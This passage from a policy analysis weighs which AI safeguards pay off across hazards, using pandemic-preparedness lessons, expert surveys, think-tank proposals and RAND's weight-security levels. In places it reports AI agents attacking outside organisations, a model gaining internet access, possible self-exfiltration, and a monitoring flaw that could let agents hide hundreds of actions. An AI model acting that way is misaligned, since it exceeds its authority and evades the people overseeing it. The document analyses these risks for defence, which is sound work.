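However, the comparison with a normal vaccine makes the preparation look faster than it was. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry credits decades of earlier research, as well as Britain's strength in clinical research. The lead time was still long, but most of it had passed before anyone needed the vaccine. The cost of preparing also includes the research that led nowhere, which is easy to forget once one platform has succeeded.

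The cost of some later preparation is clearer. In evidence to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), an official confirmed that the government's innovation agency had allocated £65 million in 2018 to create the country's first dedicated vaccine manufacturing and innovation centre. That is tiny compared with the cost of the pandemic, but it covers only one facility, not the decades of research that made the vaccines possible.

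Developers with a vaccine platform still need to know which part of a new virus to target. The "prototype pathogen" approach is meant to help with this. Researchers choose a representative virus from each family that might threaten people, develop a vaccine against it, and expect much of what they learn to apply to its relatives. There are too many viruses to prepare for each one separately. Hallett gives an estimate of 750,000 undescribed viruses in mammals and birds that could infect people and cause epidemics, but there are far fewer virus families. Coronaviruses were an obvious family to include well before 2019, since they had already caused SARS and MERS.

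A prototype is less general than a platform but more general than a vaccine for one disease. It may help little if the next virus comes from a family that nobody chose, or differs too much from the one representing its family.

### Can a plan be too general to work?

A plan that covers every emergency may not make clear what anyone should do. The British strategy had this fault and was also too focused on influenza. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found its table of responses to mild, moderate and severe outbreaks too vague to be useful. The table showed that hospitals would be able to provide only emergency services in a widespread outbreak, but not what should be done about it or who should do it.

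Writing a detailed plan for every hazard isn't a realistic alternative. Catherine Little, a senior Treasury official, told the Inquiry that her department did not have the resources to prepare specific economic responses to all possible contingencies. The Inquiry accepted that a prescriptive plan would have been of limited use, but thought the Treasury could still have prepared a range of policy options.

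Several officials answered the objection by distinguishing plans from capabilities. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, said that nobody could have a specific response ready for every eventuality, but that some generic capabilities were useful across many of them. On this view, a government should keep laboratories, trained staff and data systems ready, and decide how to combine them once it knows the threat.

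This reply holds only if someone checks that the capabilities exist and are large enough. A "flexible capability" can be as vague as a flexible plan, and the 2011 strategy was also supposed to be flexible. The Inquiry's recommendations are more demanding. Hallett wants governments to plan for a wider range of scenarios, hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and publish both the findings and the steps they will take in response.

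The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* (March 2026) replaced the 2011 document. It is organised around five routes of infection (respiratory, oral, blood or sexual, touch, and carriers such as mosquitoes) rather than one pathogen. The government aims to have a tested response plan ready for each route. This is a sensible compromise between one plan for everything and a separate plan for each disease, but there is little evidence yet on whether it works. The full findings of a national exercise with thousands of participants are not due until winter 2026.

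Pulse Today's *Government to invest £1bn as part of pandemic readiness strategy* puts the investment at £1 billion over five years. If another pandemic as expensive as Covid-19 were certain to arrive in that time, the money would pay for itself by avoiding less than 0.3% of the £376 billion cost. If the chance were one in ten, it would have to avoid just under 3%. Both requirements are modest, even without counting the lives saved. But the programme is low-regret rather than no-regret, because even if it pays for itself on average, it loses money in a period without an outbreak unless its co-benefits cover the cost.

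### What carries over to AI

Jackson proposes drawing on civil defence and post-2001 terrorism preparedness to limit the damage from AI incidents. Following the sociologist Charles Perrow, he thinks some accidents are inevitable because failures in complex, tightly connected systems interact in ways nobody can foresee. The analogy works best where AI causes a familiar kind of damage. A hospital whose computers have stopped working has much the same immediate problem whether a person or an AI agent hacked them, and patients in an outbreak need the same care whether or not a model helped someone start it.

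But the consequences of AI hazards differ more than those of disasters. Natural disasters and terrorist attacks have different causes but similar consequences, which is why GAO found so much overlap in response and none in prevention. A biological attack fills hospitals, a cyberattack disables computers, and an agent acting outside its authority might cause no visible damage for weeks. These AI hazards may have nothing in common except the model that causes them or makes them possible, so the overlap could easily be in prevention instead. A developer that restricts access to a dangerous model may reduce all three hazards at once, while responding to them takes quite different skills, though AI incident response teams may share some procedures.

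The count of 30 out of 36 is not evidence that AI safeguards will work against many hazards, because most of the shared capabilities are for response, whereas weight security, misuse monitoring and staged access are largely preventive. The lack of overlap in prevention is not evidence against these safeguards either. It arose because arresting planners cannot prevent a hurricane, and that has no bearing on whether one restriction on a model can prevent several kinds of harm.

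Mengesha gives more reasons to be cautious about the analogy. Health and nuclear authorities coordinate through shared procedures they developed over decades, such as deadlines for reporting an outbreak and a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents. AI harms often cross categories, and may be too severe or too fast for institutions to learn by making mistakes.

The lack of time is probably the more important difference. Medical planners had trouble with categories too. Covid-19 fell between two programmes even though both dealt with infectious disease. AI planners could reduce this problem by grouping hazards by how a model comes to cause harm, much as the new British strategy groups diseases by how they spread. A thief might copy the model, a customer might misuse it through the developer's service, or the model might exceed its authority while acting as an agent. A developer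 could prepare and test a response for each route without knowing whether the eventual harm would be biological or digital, but it could not count on having the decades that the vaccine researchers had.

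## Which measures do experts and policy proposals expect to work against many hazards?

There is no tested model of how AI safeguards reduce harm, so planners have to rely on judgement, including surveys of experts and policy organisations' lists of measures they consider worthwhile under uncertainty. In the most relevant survey, experts expected the broadest benefits from measures that reveal problems, such as incident reports and outside audits. They were less positive about securing model weights and about staged access (releasing a model to a few vetted users first, then widening access in steps), although both are often called no-regret.

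### What 76 experts expected in 2024

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction or discrimination. They presented 27 measures that developers of the largest models could take. For each measure, the experts rated how far they agreed that it would effectively reduce four kinds of risk:

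- disruption of critical sectors, including by cyberattack
- negative effects on democratic processes
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks
- harmful bias and discrimination

Each expert also chose the ten measures that would work best in combination.

Experts agreed most that incident reporting, which included near misses and security threats, would work. Across the four areas, agreement ranged from 70% for bias to 91% for both critical sectors and CBRN. Risk assessment before a model's release drew 70 to 86% agreement, and third-party audits drew 62 to 87%. Almost two thirds of the experts included audits in the ten measures they picked, more than chose any other measure. Agreement on whistleblower protection was a little lower but varied least, at 66 to 75%.

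All these measures produce information, which may be why they seem useful against so many risks. An auditor can check the same model for help with weapons, weaknesses in cybersecurity and discrimination. But information prevents harm only if someone acts on it. In a preliminary survey of 15 people, one participant told Uuk and colleagues that audits would be powerful only if a model that failed could not be released. The 76 experts did not have to consider this problem, because they were told to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it.

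Opinions on measures that block harm more directly depended more on the risk. The table shows four of these measures that often appear in discussions of general safeguards. "Know-your-customer checks" means identifying users before giving them access to models with high potential for misuse, and "filtering" means monitoring for dangerous requests and outputs.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | CBRN | Bias | In expert's best ten |
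|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced information security | 63% | 49% | 66% | 36% | 41% |
| Staged deployment | 59% | 51% | 62% | 58% | 41% |
| Know-your-customer checks | 62% | 53% | 70% | 39% | 29% |
| Input and output filtering | 68% | 51% | 84% | 66% | 42% |

The survey scores may overstate how general filtering is, though they make it look like the most general of the four measures. Uuk and colleagues described filtering to the experts as covering both code that resembles malware and the genetic sequences of viruses. A filter trained to recognise one would not necessarily recognise the other, so this single survey item may combine several hazard-specific safeguards.

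### Why security and staged deployment ranked low

Information security ranked between 17th and 23rd of the 27 measures in all four areas. Staged deployment ranked 21st for critical sectors, 22nd for CBRN, and in the middle for the other two areas. These rankings weaken the argument that the two safeguards are no-regret because they help against almost everything.

The result for security looks worse than it is because many experts did not rate it. Between 21% and 25% answered "I don't know", depending on the area, which lowers the percentage who agreed. Without those answers, agreement on security rises to 80% for critical sectors and 83% for CBRN. Excluding them for every measure puts security in the upper half in both areas, while staged deployment reaches only 69% in each.

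The exact order matters little anyway. With 76 respondents, the gap between security and staged deployment for critical sectors comes down to three people.

In the comments, one expert called security a "no-brainer", and another called it a "bare minimum" that would not do much to advance AI safety. Several thought its value depended on how much more dangerous private models are than those anyone can download. If a freely available model is almost as capable as a private one, preventing theft of the private one achieves little. This objection applies to biological and cyber hazards alike, so a single change in circumstances can make a general safeguard less useful against every hazard at once.

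The main doubts about staged deployment were that some risks appear only when many people use a model, and that a patient attacker could wait for the full release.

Security's low scores for bias are relevant to whether it would be worth having if no catastrophe ever threatened, but they are little evidence of whether it would prevent one. Bias is already a problem, so a measure that reduces it brings some benefit whether or not a catastrophe threatens. The experts estimated that audits and filtering would help reduce bias but that security would do little. Security's most obvious co-benefit is protecting trade secrets, but the theft of trade secrets was not one of the risks the experts rated.

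Preparing to respond to emergencies also did poorly, although response was the part of disaster planning that applied to the most hazards. Only 16% of the experts put safety drills among their ten measures. More than 60% agreed that drills would work against threats to critical sectors and CBRN threats, but only 43% agreed for threats to democratic processes and 34% for bias. Experts explained that drills suit sudden emergencies better than slow harms. This limits the value of drills as a general remedy for AI harms, but not as preparation for several kinds of sudden attack.

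The survey's largest gap was the lack of a separate area for loss of control, such as an AI agent acting outside its authority. One of the 27 measures, restricting risky capabilities including a model's autonomy and access to tools, drew 72% agreement for critical sectors and 75% for CBRN. Experts who valued it mainly for controlling agents could express this only through their choice of ten measures or in a comment.

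The sample also has limits. Uuk and colleagues invited 303 people, but only a quarter completed the survey, and just six of those were from industry. Respondents rated every area, but only eight specialised in critical infrastructure and twelve in CBRN. They had in mind the models of mid-2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

The survey is evidence about which measures might help against several risks, but even a perfect sample would not have shown that any of them was cheap or low-regret. At least 91% of the experts considered each measure feasible, but "feasible" meant that the science was mature enough, not that companies could afford the measure. Uuk and colleagues also point out that an expert may think a measure would work and still not want anyone to adopt it.

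### What changes when experts consider feasibility

A smaller RAND study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), produced much more pessimistic results. In January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts assessed 11 categories of law and policy that might give developers a reason to reduce catastrophic risk. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can reconsider their answers as the group's views emerge.

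The experts were unsure whether most of the categories were desirable or feasible, and by the last round they had become more sceptical about feasibility. The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. The least promising included mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on who may do what.

Audits therefore came near the top in one study and near the bottom in the other, but the researchers asked different questions. Uuk and colleagues asked whether an audit would reduce risk if the law required it and everyone did their job. Romanosky and colleagues asked whether requiring audits was a feasible and desirable policy. Someone could consistently believe that audits would reduce risk under those conditions and that requiring them is infeasible or undesirable.

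A planner needs to know both how much harm a measure would prevent and how likely it is to be adopted. Suppose a mandatory audit would prevent 40 units of harm but has a one in four chance of becoming law, while a voluntary reporting scheme would prevent 15 and is almost certain to go ahead. The audit would prevent 10 units on average, so the reporting scheme is the better choice if the planner can pursue only one. If the audit had an even chance of becoming law, it would prevent 20 units on average and be the better choice.

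Disclosing risks is the only idea that did well in both studies, so it is the best supported of the general measures. However, the RAND participants favoured incentives to disclose, whereas the earlier experts had in mind a legal duty to report.

The newer *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of which risks deserve priority, with 272 experts from around the world. A ranking of risks could help a planner decide how much weight to give each hazard, but the planner would still need to know which safeguards work against it.

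### Three lists of measures for an uncertain future

Policy organisations look for measures that make sense however AI develops, rather than rating measures against particular risks. The tests they use to identify such measures differ considerably.

The least formal list comes from the Federation of American Scientists' forum on "no-regrets" actions. Besides the coordination hub, it gives five options for the US government: defining the capabilities that would signal danger, building its own capacity to test models, running war games and making contingency plans, exchanging information with developers, and working more closely with allies. The federation drew these options from the discussion and its own later analysis, and did not score them against a stated criterion.

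The main uncertainty at the forum was timing. Some participants expected artificial general intelligence within the decade, others expected it in ten or twenty years, and some thought the idea was too vague to plan for. Contingency planning is useful under most of these views because officials can practise before they know when a crisis will come. The proposed war games would cover several types of hazard, including misuse by terrorists and loss of control. The other options are meant to apply generally, but nobody at the forum appears to have checked each one against each hazard.

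IFP, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, sets out an explicit test in its August 2026 proposals on automated AI research. A month earlier, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to "pace" such research. IFP considers it uncertain how much automation would speed up AI progress, but thinks the government should prepare anyway. It proposes that any measure should:

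1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
4. avoid systematically putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

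The third criterion is closest to the idea of no-regret, but it is easier to satisfy because it uses the word "or". A measure with low costs and no benefits would pass, although it would be low-regret at best. A measure with clear benefits could also pass even if its costs were larger.

IFP recommends 23 measures that it believes meet all five criteria. One is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models. IFP argues that this would improve the government's understanding of many AI risks even if research were never fully automated. This is a reasonable argument for funding the center as a general safeguard, and the cost is small for a national government.

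Several other measures would develop technology for verifying that countries are keeping to an agreement on AI. These are better described as option-preserving, because they keep an international agreement possible, but much of the money would be wasted if no government ever wanted one. Tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment fit the third criterion less easily. They reduce companies' sales in every future, so they meet the criterion only if the government has other reasons to want a technological lead.

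IFP considers different types of hazard: AI that makes attacks easier more quickly than defenders can respond, loss of control, and the concentration of power in one company. But to make society more resilient, it recommends separate investments in cybersecurity and biosecurity. In effect, it would fund two hazard-specific safeguards instead of looking for one that covers both. As in the worked example, this becomes expensive as the list of hazards grows.

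The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used the most systematic method. Its *AI Preparedness* starts with more than 40 policy options and tests them against five possible futures. In "Plateau", progress slows. In "Big AI", a few companies dominate. In "Arms Race", the United States and China are rivals. In "Diplomacy", a serious incident or convincing evidence of danger is followed by cooperation. In "Takeoff", AI systems automate their own development.

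The evaluators scored each option for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the futures. They also said how confident they were in recommending it and voted for their ten favourites. CFG kept 20 options and flagged any of these as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw a significant downside in a particular future. This resembles RAND's method for the water agency, but with human judgement instead of a computer model and five futures instead of 200.

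CFG's five futures differ in how fast AI advances, who controls it and how governments behave. No two differ only in whether the danger is biological or digital, so an option can do well in all five and still help against only one hazard. For example, AI-powered cyber defence for critical infrastructure protects against cyberattacks, which are a threat in all five futures, but it would do nothing against an engineered virus. Another of CFG's options, research on making models harder to misuse, is more likely to reduce several hazards.

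CFG also applies "robust" to policies with goals beyond safety. It wants to strengthen Europe's strategic position, and its first recommendation is to unify the continent's capital markets so that technology companies can raise money more easily. That might be good policy in all five futures without protecting anyone from a dangerous model.

| List | How its options were chosen | Main uncertainty covered | Treatment of hazard type |
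|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | Discussion and later analysis, without scoring | When advanced AI will arrive | War games would cover several hazards |
| IFP | Five stated criteria | Whether AI research becomes automated, and how fast AI then improves | Separate measures for cyber and biology |
| CFG | Evaluators' scores across five futures | Speed of progress, market power and international relations | Not varied separately |

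CFG also warns that its recommendations work as a system, and that adopting only some of them may not bring even part of the benefit. For instance, a jointly run European AI laboratory would need the computing capacity that another recommendation is meant to provide. An option that pays off only when governments adopt several others isn't no-regret by itself, even if the whole package works well.

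### Do such lists favour easy measures?

A list of measures that nearly everyone can accept may leave out the ones that would prevent the most harm. CFG says it prefers "robust, tractable interventions" to politically challenging ones, and much of the American federation's list is planning, coordination and information sharing.

The earlier worked example shows why this could matter. The measure costs 1, brings a co-benefit of 1 and prevents 2 of the 100 units of harm from any hazard. It is no-regret in the strict sense, but it leaves 98 units of harm. A government could adopt ten measures like this without making a mistake in any of them and still be badly exposed.

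Testing measures across many futures can also rule out strong ones. CFG acknowledges that the same policy can be essential in one future and counterproductive in another. A planner who kept only options that did well everywhere would discard the biological safeguard in the worked example, even though no other option did as well against the biological hazard.

However, this criticism doesn't fit the lists perfectly. CFG recommended unifying capital markets even though it gave that measure its lowest mark for political tractability and its highest for difficulty. The export controls IFP proposes are also costly and controversial.

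The survey by Uuk and colleagues also suggests that political caution isn't the only reason to prefer reports and audits. Its experts could ignore political obstacles, and they still chose audits, incident reports and risk assessments more often than restrictions on what models can do or bans on high-stakes uses. But they were choosing compulsory measures under a competent regulator, so their confidence doesn't extend to the weaker, voluntary versions that a policy list might propose.

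IFP answers the objection better by treating easy measures as preparation for hard ones. It wants the government and companies to agree in advance on thresholds for dangerous automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power towards safety research, defence or wider use of existing AI. IFP does not think present evidence justifies such a shift. But it argues that the planning has to come first, because events may later move too fast and an unprepared government might respond to public alarm with something worse, such as a ban on new data centres.

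On this view, the modest measures are valuable mainly because they let the government put a severe one in place faster. This is a good reason to adopt them if the government will take that severe measure. The RAND participants thought that comprehensive federal measures against catastrophic AI risks were unlikely within five to ten years. If they are right, the modest measures will have to be worth adopting even without the stronger action they were meant to make possible.

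## Does protecting model weights pay off whichever hazard emerges?

Protecting a model's weights reduces harm from every hazard that begins with someone, or the model itself, copying them. It does little when a customer misuses the developer's service or an AI agent misuses access it already has. Basic protection is probably worth its cost even if no dangerous capability appears, because it also protects the developer's business. Protection against theft by the most capable governments is much harder to justify unless stolen weights could cause severe harm.

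Training a frontier model takes expertise, data and a lot of money. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND (2024) cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who takes the weights avoids all of this. The thief still needs hardware to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but may be able to work that out from the weights. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent for about 750 words.

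The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Developers train some of these into the model, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove them and distribute the unrestricted version widely. Other safeguards, such as monitoring, run on the developer's servers and don't affect a copy elsewhere. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support work on biological weapons, and said it had banned the accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that Anthropic could discover this partly because its models run on a system it oversees. Anthropic would not have seen the same activity on a stolen copy.

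Preventing the theft of a model's weights reduces both biological and cyber risks, because a stolen copy can help design a pathogen or break into a computer network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that thieves don't have the legal, commercial and reputational reasons for caution that developers have.

### RAND's five security levels

Thieves differ enormously in ability, so RAND defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker that each should stop.

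| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Some of the measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access controls, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, tracking of copies, outside security reviews |
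| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Tightly restricted access, software that makes copying difficult, an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of weights while the model runs, four independent layers of security |
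| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

To set the levels, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from cracking passwords to an armed break-in, and asked security experts how likely each kind of attacker was to succeed. RAND generally placed each countermeasure at the lowest level where attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks. Eight of the methods are probably beyond criminals and insiders but feasible for states.

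The levels therefore rest on expert judgement, and the experts agreed much more about the lower levels than the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Both opinions weaken the case for SL5, which is unnecessary if the first group is right and ineffective if the second is.

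One of the more promising SL4 measures limits how fast data can leave the developer's systems. The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes of storage. A terabyte takes about 17 minutes to transfer at one gigabyte per second but nearly four months at 100 kilobytes per second, which gives the developer much longer to notice a theft. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a related scheme to lengthen a covert theft from minutes or hours to days or years. RAND's experts disagreed about limits on outgoing data. Some considered them very effective and compatible with normal use, while others thought they would hamper normal use without stopping thieves.

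The upper levels also take a long time to reach. RAND (2024) estimated that developers could complete most of its urgent recommendations within about a year. These include gathering all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. The measures needed against the most capable states might take around five years, though RAND offered that figure only as an example. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and thought that no developer could protect an internet-connected model against those states.

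### How well do developers protect their weights?

Almost all the developers' policies that METR compared include weight security, but few outsiders can check how well it works. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's commitment to be "highly protected" against most attackers once its models reach a certain level of capability. The commitment covers criminal groups, corporate spies and Anthropic's own employees. Among state programmes, it covers only those that use broad, untargeted techniques. This is close to SL3, and Anthropic expected to need protection against state-level thieves later. The paper criticises Anthropic for not setting a quantitative threshold, without which an outsider can't tell whether it is "highly protected".

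In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit working towards the highest security level, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or becoming established at SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4. She said this was her own estimate, since companies don't publish their levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had made no public commitments on security.

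According to the same report, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. RAND does count at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model reported in January 2024. The lack of known thefts is weak evidence that weights are safe, because national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The podcast host Rob Wiblin considers it "entirely possible" that China is already stealing weights from American companies, but he gives no evidence.

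There have been break-ins that did not reach the weights, as far as anyone has disclosed. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, three researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model in July 2026 to enter OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. From there they reached some internal systems, including OpenAI's main code repository. In October another security company, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked into Anthropic and gained access to channels where employees discussed sensitive details of its models. (OpenAI then announced that it would work with Cathedral to test its own defences.)

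OpenAI told Reuters that the repository doesn't contain its weights, so the Hacktron break-in doesn't show how well OpenAI protects them. But the team had only three people, far fewer than the ten that SL3 should withstand, and they had help from an AI model. RAND measured attackers in people and dollars, and warned in 2024 that some attacks might become much easier. If a model can do the work of several experts, a small group can mount an attack that once needed a large one, and a company that met SL3 in 2024 may no longer meet it, even if its security hasn't changed.

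*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public plan for SL5, though it is still a draft. It aims to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. The design separates the developer's research network from all outside networks and keeps the weights in enclaves inside the research network. Each enclave sits in a single building, and large transfers between enclaves travel on encrypted physical media. Developers who train one model across several sites might have to stop doing so or find a very different method.

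Some of what the design requires does not exist yet. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for instance, rely on the host computer's processor for protections that the draft places in the AI chip itself, and chipmakers take years to add such features. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

### Which hazards does it reduce?

Weight security directly prevents theft by criminals or states, provided that the developer has blocked every route a thief could use. Good protection against hacking doesn't stop a bribed employee from handing over the weights.

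RAND's security levels don't cover misuse of the developer's ordinary service, so a developer could reach SL5 and still offer a service that answers dangerous questions about biology.

Distillation is harder to classify. A developer trains one model on another's outputs to give it some of the original's abilities. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that the new model can gain these abilities without the original's safeguards. The result resembles theft, but the copier uses the service instead of breaking into the servers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale.

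RAND includes distillation among its 38 methods, and one SL3 measure limits the number of queries made with the same credentials. But an attacker can spread the queries over many accounts, or buy other people's conversations with the model instead. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points out that companies may find it fairly simple to stop direct attacks, but much harder to stop these purchases.

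OpenAI builds its own defences mostly into the service and the model's training, not the storage of the weights. They include investigations of coordinated accounts and classifiers, programs that detect suspicious use. In an internal test, attackers tried to recover the hidden reasoning that a model generates before it answers, which is especially useful for training a copy. They succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The improvement is large but covers only the hidden reasoning, so a copier can still learn from the visible answers.

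An agent that misuses authorised access doesn't need to take the weights anywhere either. In the 2026 incidents, AI agents attacked other organisations while running on their developer's own systems. Some of the engineering for weight security is still useful here. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes disconnecting the systems that train its most capable models from the live internet, which is similar to the isolation SL5 requires. But OpenAI concluded from the incidents that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone, and now also monitors what its agents do.

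Weight security also helps if a model tries to copy itself to outside servers. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider, and expect the defences against it to overlap substantially with those against states. A physical limit on outgoing data works equally well whether a spy or the model is sending the data. The overlap isn't complete, because a model may have opportunities that a spy lacks, such as writing the code that monitors it. Their current draft contains no measures specific to this threat.

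Internal monitoring can also have flaws that a model could exploit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found one in OpenAI's monitoring that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

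### What is it worth if no hazard appears?

If none of these hazards appears, weight security must justify its cost through other benefits, mainly protecting an expensive product. *AI Security Priorities* puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and warns that theft could also erase years of a country's technological advantage. The national benefit of preventing theft may be large, but the company that trained the model receives little of it and has no commercial reason to pay for it.

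Weights are also only some of a company's secrets. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) studies how to protect research methods and design know-how. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so these methods are very valuable. They are in code, documents and people's heads, and an employee can give one away in a conversation. The former Google employee whom a jury convicted in January 2026 had stolen thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology. A limit on outgoing data that would stop a thief from taking terabytes of weights would do little to protect documents.

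Basic measures such as multifactor login and email security protect both kinds of secret. As the protection of weights becomes more specialised, it does less for the rest of the business.

Higher levels of protection are also more burdensome. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find that the first two levels of protection for research methods add little burden, the third adds a noticeable one, and the fourth and fifth are likely to change how a company operates. They expect the highest levels to conflict with productivity more for methods than for weights, but RAND says SL4 for weights also requires significantly larger sacrifices of convenience and efficiency than SL3.

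A company that puts off security work may have to rush it later. In August 2026 OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. After one of its models gained limited internet access in September, the company also paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. The pause was meant to contain models rather than to stop thieves, but it shows that security work can take research time as well as money.

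The financial case for protecting weights can differ greatly between security levels, as some invented figures show. Suppose that losing its weights would cost a developer $1 billion in business, and that SL3 cuts the yearly chance of theft by criminals or insiders from 5% to 1%. SL3 would then save the company an average of $40 million a year, so it is worth buying for less than that even if the model is harmless. Now suppose that SL5 cuts the yearly chance of theft by a leading state from 10% to 2%. It would save an average of $80 million a year, which is far less than it would cost if isolated networks and slower research came to $1 billion a year.

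If the stolen model would also do $50 billion of harm to other people, SL5 would prevent an average of $4 billion of harm a year, four times its cost, but the company would still lose money on it.

### Freely available models

Some experts in the 2024 survey pointed out that these savings shrink if anyone can download an equally capable model. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, were about four months behind the best closed ones.

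In the example, suppose that the $50 billion of harm would occur evenly over a year, and that an equally dangerous open-weight model appears after four months. Preventing the theft then avoids only a third of the harm. SL5 would prevent about $1.3 billion of harm a year on average, which is not much more than it costs. If the total harm were $30 billion, SL5 would not be worth buying.

Open-weight models can catch up faster in one skill than in another, so planners need to know the lag for the dangerous ability, which could be much longer or shorter than the four-month average. CBS News reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, trails the best closed models overall by the company's own account but beats some of them at rebuilding software projects from scratch.

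Developers also withhold some models. OpenAI, for example, didn't release GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. An open-weight model that is four months behind the best released model is further behind a better unreleased one, so stealing the unreleased model would give the thief a larger advantage. Each new model also has its own lead over open-weight models. Four months can be valuable if other people use the time to repair software that the model could attack, but less so if they don't.

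If companies can use a closed model's answers to improve an open-weight one, a practice called distillation, the lag between the two may be short partly because the developer protects its weights much better than its service. Spending more on protecting the weights would then do little to lengthen the lag.

### Which levels pay for themselves?

SL1 and SL2 are easy to justify commercially. They consist mostly of ordinary good practice, and they protect customer data and research methods as well as the weights. SL3 probably also pays for itself at a company with a valuable model, because insiders and industrial spies threaten its business whether or not the model is dangerous. That depends on how much SL3 costs, and a company whose rivals publish similar models has less to protect.

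SL4 is a doubtful investment for the company but a more plausible one for the country. RAND estimates that each leading state can carry out more than a hundred operations a year of the kind that SL4 should stop. A state might well use one to steal a commercially important model, so a government that wants to keep a technological lead may have reason to share the cost of SL4 even without a catastrophic hazard.

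SL5 is different because it is meant to stop very expensive attacks. A state has little reason to spend $1 billion stealing a model that costs a few hundred million to train, unless it can't build the model itself or the model is worth far more than its training cost. Thiergart and colleagues accordingly say that a primary use for SL5 is protecting a company that is close to fully automating AI research. If models never become that powerful or dangerous, most of the spending on SL5 would be wasted.

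Commercial benefits don't guarantee that a company will buy even the cheaper levels. Five people told Reuters that some OpenAI employees had raised concerns about security since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, and some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that leaders in such close competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, this is the same problem as Mumbai's neglected flood defences, and a legal duty could be useful even where security pays for itself.

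The SL5 Task Force wants developers to start now on the parts of SL5 with long lead times, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting, so that they could activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. This would cost less than building all of SL5 now. IFP similarly recommends government action to keep SL5 possible, and says in its proposal for a national AI security sprint that each step would be useful even without the others. That makes the steps less risky to adopt one at a time, but doesn't show that they would be worthwhile if nobody ever needed SL5.

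Taking six months to activate SL5 may also be too slow. If a developer waits until it has trained a dangerous model, and open-weight models do catch up within four months, SL5 would be ready at least two months after anyone could download the same abilities. To avoid this, the developer would have to activate SL5 before training the model, without knowing whether the model will be dangerous.

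## How much of a misuse-monitoring system can be reused for a new hazard?

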